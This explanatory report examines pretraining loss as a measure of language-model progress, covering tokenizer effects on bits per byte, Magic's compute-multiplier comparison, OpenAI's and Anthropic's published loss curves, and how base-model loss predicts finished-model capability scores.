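Loss per token depends on how much text each token covers. For example, two models might read the same million bytes of text. The first has a loss of 1.00 per token and a tokenizer that averages 4.0 bytes per token. The second has a loss of 1.05 and averages 4.4 bytes.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.4 |
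| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 227,273 |
| Total penalty in bits | 360,674 | 344,280 |
| Bits per byte | 0.361 | 0.344 |

The second model predicts the text better even though its loss per token is higher. Each of its tokens covers more text, so it makes fewer predictions and each one is harder.

This affects comparisons between the leading labs. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's models have a lower perplexity per token than OpenAI's because Anthropic splits each word into more tokens. It can also affect comparisons within one lab, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o that Mowshowitz treats with caution. OpenAI roughly doubled its vocabulary between the two, and larger vocabularies usually produce longer tokens, so a curve not corrected for token length would make GPT-4o look somewhat worse than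 it is.

Converting loss to bits per byte removes the distortion caused by different tokenizers. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy corrected for tokenizers differently and found that Meta's Llama Scout predicted text substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer, though many papers call it independent. The paper considers untrained models that give every token the same probability. If the tokens are the 256 possible bytes, such a model scores exactly 8 bits per byte. If there are 200,000 tokens averaging 4.4 bytes, it scores 4.0. The second model scores better because its tokenizer's builders filled the vocabulary with strings that are common in real text. Even at the same vocabulary size of 200,000, two published tokenizers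 gave untrained models scores that differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English web text.

Any measure that removes this head start has another flaw. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a measure can't give equal scores to all untrained models if it also gives its best score only to the true probabilities and equal scores to models with equal predictions. The head start seems a minor objection when the question is which model predicts a text better, since a good tokenizer does help with that. It matters more when researchers use bits per byte to judge how much each model has learned.

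Schaeffer and Koyejo also question whether lower bits per byte means a more useful model. They analysed 85 versions of a small model, each with a different tokenizer, that another researcher had trained on the same documents. Bits per byte on the test problems and their reference answers had only weak correlations with the scores, from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics. (A strong link would give a correlation near −1.)

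The Earth's core question from the previous section shows how this can happen. The model gave "iron" a probability of 0.22, which is a penalty of 2.2 bits, and gave the four options together a probability of 0.32. About 1.6 of the 2.2 bits therefore reflect the chance that the model would write something other than one of the options, such as a full sentence, and only 0.6 bits reflect the chance that it would choose a wrong option. A second model that gave each option twice the probability would have a penalty of 1.2 bits, but it would be no better at telling iron from basalt. In 49 trained models, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that changing the tokenizer mostly affected the part of the penalty unrelated to choosing the right option.

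These models were small, trained on about 10 billion tokens each, and their scores differed by little more than the random variation between runs. These results are weak evidence about models that differ a thousandfold in computation, but they suggest that a small gap in bits per byte between two labs' models may come from something other than ability.

### What else changes the figure

The choice of text affects loss the most. In Magic's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model scored 0.202 bits per byte on private code, 0.404 on research papers and 0.678 on worked mathematics, so a loss is nearly meaningless without a description of the text. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data and in their own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two labs' curves but not their heights.

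Models' rankings by loss change less from one text to another than the losses themselves, at least when the models differ a lot. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on nine collections of text, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on three groups of these collections (web text, code and a miscellaneous mix) correlated strongly, though losses on single collections sometimes agreed less well. But the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and large models do better on nearly everything. When two models are similar in strength, which one has the lower loss can depend on the choice of text.

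Loss also depends on how the test text was prepared. Research papers are mostly PDF files, and the parser that extracts their text leaves its own line breaks, broken words and garbled equations. Magic notes that a model can learn the patterns left by the parser its developers used. Testing with the same parser would then give the model an advantage unrelated to understanding papers. Formatting can cause the same problem. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives Z zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is negative infinity, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, even though it could still be extremely capable.

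A model's loss is lower on passages it has memorised, and rewording them before testing doesn't always prevent this. Magic had a language model reword documents about medicine and health, and found that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra still predicted specific numbers and phrases from the originals suspiciously well, which Magic attributes to memorisation.

Finally, the software that runs the model may have faults. Magic tested its rivals' models with two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, on two types of Nvidia chip, and found problems with some of the setups. Such a fault could make a model look worse than it is, and readers couldn't detect it from the published figure.

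### Magic's comparison of September 2026

Magic's post is a detailed attempt to compare models from different labs while dealing with most of these problems. It claims that the company's pretraining recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models. Magic trained its current recipe, V5, at four scales and measured bits per byte on three kinds of held-out text:

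- private code, from Magic's own codebase and from codebases it had bought from other startups
- recent research papers with few citations
- private mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions, which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had written and Magic had filtered for correct answers

The figure in brackets in the table is Magic's estimate of how many times more computation the rival needed than V5 would need to reach the same loss.

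| Model | Training computation (operations) | Private code | Research papers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.55 × 10^24 | 0.206 (29) | 0.415 (24) | 0.710 (72) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10^24 | 0.202 (48) | 0.404 (45) | 0.678 (127) |
| Kimi K2 | 2.95 × 10^24 | 0.205 (31) | 0.421 (41) | 0.695 (58) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.60 × 10^24 | 0.203 (47) | 0.406 (35) | 0.619 (15) |
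| Magic V5, smallest | about 10^21 | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| Magic V5, second | 1.12 × 10^22 | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| Magic V5, third | 1.58 × 10^23 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic V5, largest | 1.63 × 10^24 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

Magic's largest model did better than all four rivals on all three kinds of text, and by Magic's count it used less computation than any of them. This result doesn't depend on curve-fitting.

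The computation figures come from the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token:

computation ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 48.85 billion active parameters by Magic's count, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 9.67 × 10^24 operations. The rule leaves out some of the computation used to relate each token to earlier ones, which Magic says is a minor share for these models. It also leaves out computation spent on experiments and on preparing data.

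### Where the multipliers come from

Magic fitted a curve to the results of its own runs on each kind of text. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law, and its usual form is:

loss = E + A / C^b

C is the computation, and A and b are positive numbers chosen to fit the results. E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, because some of any text is unpredictable. Magic describes its fits as power laws but does not publish the constants. It then finds the point where the curve reaches a rival's loss and compares the computation:

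multiplier = rival's computation / computation at which Magic's curve reaches the rival's loss

On private code, the curve reaches DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss of 0.202 at about 2.0 × 10^23 operations. DeepSeek V4 Pro used 9.67 × 10^24, about 48 times as many. Magic's third model also scored 0.202, using 1.58 × 10^23 operations, so the ratio between the two actual runs is about 61.

Rounding is enough to explain the difference. Magic gives losses to three decimal places, and the curve is fairly flat in this range. Magic's multipliers imply that the curve reaches Nemotron's 0.203 at about 1.4 × 10^23 operations and V4 Pro's 0.202 at about 2.0 × 10^23, so a gap of roughly 0.001 bits per byte corresponds to about 40% more computation. The fitted figure is probably more reliable because it uses all of Magic's runs, but the "about 50" in Magic's introduction is as precise as the data allow.

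Because the curve is flat, a large compute multiplier can also correspond to a small difference in prediction. Magic used ten times as much computation for its largest model as for its third, but the loss on private code fell by only 4%.

A multiplier applies to one kind of text, and V4 Pro's multiplier varied widely even among research papers. It was 120 for computer science, 48 for engineering, 29 for physics and 21 for mathematics. Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research, and it chose its training data accordingly. Some of its advantage in computer science presumably comes from that choice rather than from better training methods.

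The post also says that matching V4 Pro cost Magic about $0.5 million, that its largest run cost about $4 million, and that DeepSeek's recipe would need more than $100 million to produce an equally capable model. The last figure is the least certain because it assumes that Magic's advantage would persist if DeepSeek trained a much larger model. The multipliers need no extrapolation, since all the rivals' losses fall within the range of Magic's own runs.

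### Precautions and remaining doubts

To limit contamination, Magic removed copies of public code libraries from the private codebases. It also removed any document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data or was too similar to it overall. Magic couldn't check for overlap with its rivals' training data, which it doesn't have, but any such overlap would have helped the rivals. It prepared the test documents with a different parser from the one it uses for training. After finding the software faults, it also had Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, check the rivals' results on Fireworks's own system.

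For tests of factual knowledge, Magic had another company's model reword or summarise the source documents, so that the models being tested couldn't score well just by reciting them. It wrote these tests once per model generation and ran them once, to avoid tuning its recipe to them. It fitted curves for 167 subject areas across all its tests, including subjects it had deliberately neglected in training, such as local news and sport.

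The mathematics test is the least convincing of the three, because Kimi K3 wrote the solutions. A base model trained on a lot of AI-written reasoning may predict that style well without being better at mathematics. That could be one reason Nemotron beats V4 Pro so clearly on this test. Magic's charts show V4 Pro slightly ahead on private code and on research papers overall, although Magic says Nemotron outperforms it "across the board".

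The choice of rivals also makes Magic look somewhat better, because it could only test models whose base weights are public. It says that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are about 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. On private code, Magic's multiplier over Kimi K2 is 31, so its multiplier would be roughly 12 over Kimi K3 and 9 over Muse Spark. These figures are rough because they combine measurements from different tests. The multipliers may also make developers look less efficient if they want a model that takes less computation to run. Such developers often train a smaller model for longer than is efficient for training, which raises the computation needed to reach a given loss.

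Outsiders can't check the central claim. When Magic published the post, it had not released the model, and much of the test data was private. The post lists active parameters and training tokens for every rival but leaves both blank for Magic's own models, so readers can't recalculate how much computation Magic used. An explanation is especially needed for Magic's claim that its recipe became 24 times as efficient between July and September 2026, after an 11-fold gain in the previous step and a 1.9-fold gain in the one before that. Magic credits its progress to tens of changes to the design, training method and data, but does not list them or say how much each contributed.

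## What do the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic show?

Magic's comparison leaves out the GPT and Claude models, whose base weights are private. Outsiders knew little about how those models' losses had changed over the years until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's figures. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but considered it more urgent for the industry to agree on safety measures. Anthropic published its curve twelve days later.

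### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured 13 models on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The rounded values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from a short summary, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The more exact values come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by 机器之心, a Chinese AI news outlet.

| Model | Year | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
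| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

In four years, the per-token uncertainty of OpenAI's released models fell from the equivalent of a choice among 2.69 equally likely tokens to a choice among 2.14. Small differences per token add up over a long text. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.143 lower per token than GPT-4o's, so its total loss over 100 tokens is 14.3 lower. If both models use the same tokenizer, Astra gives a typical 100-token stretch of this code a probability about 1.6 million times as high as GPT-4o does (e^14.3).

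### Which abilities came at which loss?

Pachocki also connects loss with what the models could do. According to overfeed.news, the post says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". That matches GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining run, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

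Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.693 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. There is no known reason why new abilities should appear at that level.

OpenAI could reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain, who work at the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the second rate continued, the loss would fall from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months, by the spring of 2027. This is a rough extrapolation because the second line covers only nine months. Pachocki also thinks another burst of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

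Predicting what a model with a loss of 0.69 could do is much harder. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to the chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This seems a serious limitation, because Pachocki could match 0.76 with advanced mathematics only after a model had done the mathematics. The abilities are also those of finished models, with their post-training and tools, and models with equal losses can differ greatly in ability. The chart therefore supports a forecast that a model with a much lower loss will probably do something new, but not a forecast of what that will be.

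Raschka is more impressed by the chart and finds it fascinating how well a measure of next-token prediction still tracks models' perceived performance in the real world. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point, because a measure can put models in roughly the right order without letting anyone predict what the next one will do.

### Did pretraining stop paying off?

In 2025, reinforcement learning and agent software got most of the attention. Raschka spent much of the year disputing the view that pretraining had plateaued, arguing that it was still improving but that the work was boring. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart as the first confirmation of this improvement from a closed lab.

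The chart also suggests that people who thought pretraining was contributing little to OpenAI's new products were right. OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

GPT-4.5 cut the loss by 0.028 in the middle of the flat years, so pretraining had not reached a limit and OpenAI could still train a better predictor. Some of the flatness also comes from counting products built on an old base, as o1 probably was, which add points to the chart without new pretraining runs. In Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same, which suggests that OpenAI's main line of models took until 2026 to catch up with GPT-4.5.

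Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The group notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Pretraining loss could hardly have shown this change. Pachocki says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not reduce perplexity.

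gw thinks the loss fell so quickly in 2026 because OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and could then use two years of research improvements and added computing power all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, which gw calls common knowledge. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model internally named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That date is close to the February break in METR's fit. gw estimates that the next big model came five or six months after Spud, which is enough time for a very large training run, since outsiders think one takes three or four months.

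gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It is plausible, and it would make the slope since February a poor guide to the future, because a company can use up a two-year backlog only once. A longer average might be better. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.041 a year. That is still nearly twice the rate of the flat years, but only about a quarter of the recent one.

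### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures offer a partial check on this explanation, since a backlog at OpenAI would not affect Claude. 机器之心 gives these values from Anthropic's chart:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
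| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| First internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Second internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Third internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Each lab used its own units and, as oaoage notes, its own code, so Claude 1's 0.313 does not mean that it predicted text three times as well as GPT-4, which came out in the same month.

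Percentage falls in loss can't be compared between labs either, because some texts are less predictable than others. From March 2023 to November 2026, the lowest loss in Anthropic's figures fell by 28% and the lowest in OpenAI's by about 20%, but this is not evidence that Anthropic made more progress. Suppose the unpredictable part of the loss is 0.5 on one lab's code and 0.1 on the other's, and both labs make the same progress by halving the rest. The first lab's loss might go from 0.9 to 0.7, a fall of 22%, and the second's from 0.3 to 0.2, a fall of 33%.

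Comparing each lab with its own past is safer. A change of units, such as from natural logarithms to bits, multiplies every value on a curve by the same number, so it can't create a bend or move one to a different year. Both curves have a flat stretch in which several products have nearly the same loss, and both fall in 2026.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's curve bends as sharply as OpenAI's. 机器之心 says it turns steeply downwards in 2026, but the article gives no values for the 14 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, when the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250. If that drop was gradual, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year up to April 2026 and then about twice as fast, counting the internal models. If nearly all of it came with Mythos Preview, the loss fell around five times as fast in 2026 as before. A gradual drop would fit gw's explanation well, because OpenAI's curve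 would then bend much more sharply than that of a lab without the same backlog. A sudden drop would suggest that something was speeding up pretraining at both companies.

Release dates can also be a misleading measure of progress. By August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model it had released by early December. Kaplan confirms that the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one in use inside the company. METR's lines for OpenAI use release dates and leave out the internal model, so a change in how long OpenAI holds its models before release would bend the lines even if research progressed at a steady rate.

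### Could the 2026 fall be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from the way the company measured it. In one version of the argument, summarised by Ivanov, the test consists of code and recent models are trained with more focus on code, so they would do better on the test even if they hadn't improved at predicting anything else.

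Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on the ten OLMES benchmarks rather than by their loss on one fixed text. They found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If data matters that much at the leading labs too, a change in OpenAI's data could easily change its models' loss on code.

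Ivanov replies that this doesn't seem to matter much, because open-weight models' losses on code correlate strongly with their losses on other text. That correlation makes it unlikely that the fall is only an artefact. But a lab that raised the share of code in its training mix from 30% to 50% could still lower its loss on code more than its loss on prose. Raschka gives choosing that share as an example of the unglamorous work that may bring future gains. Anthropic also tested on code, so its curve doesn't show whether loss on prose fell as much.

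Another METR finding, reported by 机器之心, gives Ord's concern some support. OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, but the rise in Epoch index scores has not sped up to the same degree. The models may have improved less than the fall in loss suggests, or the index may not rise in proportion to that fall.

OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is a weaker reason to doubt the 2026 fall. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change and the new tokens cover 5% more text on average, GPT-4o's 0.904 is equivalent to about 0.861 in the old tokens, and OpenAI made more progress in the flat years than the chart shows. But a tokenizer change could explain the later fall from 0.904 to 0.761 only if OpenAI had switched again, to tokens about 16% shorter.

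OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Chance could easily explain the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.143, especially as OpenAI tested every model on the same code. Overuse of the set is a more realistic worry. It is OpenAI's main evaluation set, and if researchers keep choosing the recipes that do best on it, they will gradually fit their models to its peculiarities. Mowshowitz thinks the curve's shape could be an artefact, but doubts it. His doubt seems right for the fall as a whole, though the exact steepness is much less certain.

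### What the labs left out

Neither lab published how much computation it used to train each model. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart to show training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That would help show whether the loss fell because OpenAI used more computation or because its methods and data improved. It would also make it possible to calculate compute multipliers like those Magic calculated for open-weight models.

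Anthropic came closer to showing how much of the fall in its loss came from better methods. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, say that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms. But an upper limit for most models doesn't show how much computation rose from one model to the next, so outsiders still can't work out how much better methods contributed.

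The labs also didn't test their models on a shared text. Scoring both companies' models in bits per byte on the same few thousand pages of new prose, mathematics and code would make their losses comparable and do much to answer Ord's question about code. Mowshowitz wants every frontier lab, including Google, to publish its losses, ideally in a form that allows such comparisons, but would accept separate curves as a start.

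## How well does a base model's strength predict the finished model's?

Pretraining loss predicts finished models' ability fairly well when the models differ widely in strength or have had similar post-training. Two base models with nearly the same loss can still lead to finished models that differ greatly in ability.

Ivanov offers the best evidence that a base model's loss predicts much of the finished model's strength. For 19 open-weight reasoning models, a simple formula using only the base model's loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

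### What the Epoch index measures

No single benchmark can rank every model since 2023, because the tests that challenged GPT-4 are too easy for current models and the tests that challenge current models would have given GPT-4 a score near zero. The ECI gets round this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale:

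expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The slope, a, is how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a hard one 160, both with a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Expected score, easy benchmark | Expected score, hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
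| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

A computer estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit thousands of real scores. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different tests, as long as enough other models were run on both sets to establish how much harder one set is than the other.

The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or units, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gap is therefore half the difference between those two models' scores, but it doesn't represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale, because the size of a point depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

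A single overall score also hides differences between subjects. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation, the company adapted Epoch's program and added its own benchmarks. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

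### Ivanov's regression

Ivanov started with every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and a public base model, and left out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available computer. The remaining 19 came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Using the base models' losses, corrected for differences between tokenizers, Ivanov fitted a formula of this form:

ECI = constant − b × loss + c × release date in years

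The fitted value of c is 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two companies start from base models with the same loss and one releases its reasoning model a year after the other, the formula predicts that the later model will score 6.9 points higher, which is nearly the gap between o1 and GPT-5.

Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress in open-weight models would have happened even if base models had stopped getting better at predicting text. This estimate matters for proposals to limit pretraining loss. Ivanov got similar results with loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. Narrowing the data further, for instance to one lab's models, changed the estimate more, but 52% always stayed within the margin of error.

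The 90% figure describes loss and date together, so loss alone must account for less. The figure is also partly due to the wide range of model sizes, since one can guess that a trillion-parameter model will beat one with 8 billion without measuring loss. Even with 90% of the variation accounted for, the typical error is about a third as large as the typical spread between models (the square root of 0.1 is 0.32). An error of that size is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but often too large to rank two close competitors.

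The 6.9 points are also hard to break down by cause, because release date stands in for everything other than loss that improved over time, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at the time of use, and training data that resembles the benchmarks. The formula may also underestimate these gains. A lab that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too, so the formula will attribute some of the gains from its post-training to its low loss.

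Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models. Open-weight developers can fine-tune on the outputs of stronger closed models, much as the K2 Team did with other companies' open reasoning models. The leading labs have no stronger model to copy, so their gains at a fixed loss may come more slowly. But they also spend more on reinforcement learning, which could speed those gains up.

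### Equal losses, unequal models

Kaplan argues that loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, citing individual models rather than a regression. The table shows the AECI scores from Kaplan's article, as listed by oaoage, beside Epoch AI's public scores as of September 2026. Losses are comparable only between models from the same lab.

| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI (90% interval) |
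|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

The two indexes agree to within two points on all seven models, so Kaplan's examples don't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, though, because Anthropic's index uses much of Epoch's data.

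The biggest jumps came when a lab moved from ordinary chat models to reasoning models. Epoch scores o3 18 points higher than GPT-4o, which came out 11 months earlier. The best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year, so the same gain would have taken them three years. Epoch classes only one of the three Claude models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a reasoning model, and it accounts for most of the improvement across the three. The three-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 is within the margin of error.

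GPT-4.5 is the most striking case. It had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* treats it as the end of an era, because OpenAI scaled pretraining up by another factor of ten to make it and then quietly retired it, while the industry turned to heavy reinforcement learning on existing base models.

But o3, unlike GPT-4.5, was a reasoning model, so the two differed in reasoning training as well as in base model. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model either, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored ten points higher. Some of those ten points probably come from nine more months of work on post-training. Still, the comparison suggests that a better base model produced a better chat model, and that reinforcement learning on the older base produced a larger gain.

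DeepSeek's models are a cleaner example because DeepSeek has disclosed which base they use. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, both started from the same base model. Epoch scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The April 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2, and the August version scored 155.2. The unchanged name suggests that the base model stayed the same, though a further round of pretraining is possible.

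These gains were probably uneven across subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. After a one-off jump, three of them rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for earlier ones. These three were an index of mathematics benchmarks, the length of software tasks that models can complete, and the ECI. All three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts, without tools, to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem. There was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

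### Magic's reinforcement learning trial

None of these examples shows how much a better base model helps when the post-training stays the same. Magic came closer by running a short round of reinforcement learning on two of its own base models, the larger of which was pretrained with about ten times as much computation as the smaller. It tested them on 400 private competition problems that it describes as harder than AIME, letting them reason for up to 16,000 tokens per problem.

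The larger finished model solved 72% of the problems and the smaller one 31%, although the base models' losses on worked mathematics had differed by only 9%.

Some of that gap may come from the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning. Magic plots this amount as a percentage of each model's own pretraining computation. If the two models received the same percentage, the larger one got about ten times as much in absolute terms. Part of the extra would have been used up because a larger model takes more computation to run, and the rest would have allowed more practice.

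Magic also tested other companies' finished models on the same problems. The table lists those results alongside each base model's loss, in bits per byte.

| Model | Loss, private code | Loss, research papers | Loss, mathematics | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic V5, smaller | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 | 31% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 | 65% |
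| Magic V5, larger | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 | 72% |

The first three models have almost identical losses on code and research papers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has the worst loss of the three on mathematics. Yet it solved more than twice as many problems on the mathematics test as either of the others. The obvious explanation for its lead over Magic's smaller model is that DeepSeek did far more reinforcement learning. Magic presumes that its rivals used orders of magnitude more than it did.

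That explanation doesn't work for Nemotron, which Nvidia had also put through full post-training. Magic suggests that Nvidia's post-training was weaker than DeepSeek's. Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 143.1 on the ECI, six points below the first version of V4 Pro, which supports the ranking but doesn't establish the cause. Nemotron's low loss on mathematics may also have exaggerated its ability, if it came from greater exposure to the AI-written style of the test solutions.

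A company looking only at the losses would have expected these three models to perform equally well once finished. Within Magic's own series, where one team used one recipe, the model with the lower loss had a much better result. That comparison covers only two models, but it is consistent with the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5.

### Can more pretraining make the finished model worse?

A base model with lower loss occasionally produces a worse finished model, even when both get the same post-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small Ai2 model, taken after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The later checkpoint was the better base model, but after instruction tuning it scored over 2% lower than the earlier one on several standard benchmarks.

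Springer and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model's parameters become more sensitive to change the longer pretraining lasts. When they added the same amount of random noise to a series of checkpoints, the later ones lost more of their ability. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, though in a useful direction, so the same amount of fine-tuning does more damage to the existing abilities of a model that has been pretrained for longer. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduce the damage, but the model then learns less from the new examples.

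This is unlikely to be a major problem for today's largest models. OLMo-1B was trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on about 675 tokens per active parameter but only about 20 per parameter overall, and it isn't clear which ratio matters for a mixture-of-experts model. The risk is greater for small models, which developers often train for a very long time because they are cheap to run. A lab that chooses between checkpoints of a small model by loss alone could pick the wrong one.

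### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

Researchers have argued since early 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities to a base model or only bring out those it already has. If it can only bring them out, the base model sets a ceiling that a lab could estimate before paying for post-training. Otherwise, a base model's results are a weaker guide. The researchers have mostly used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

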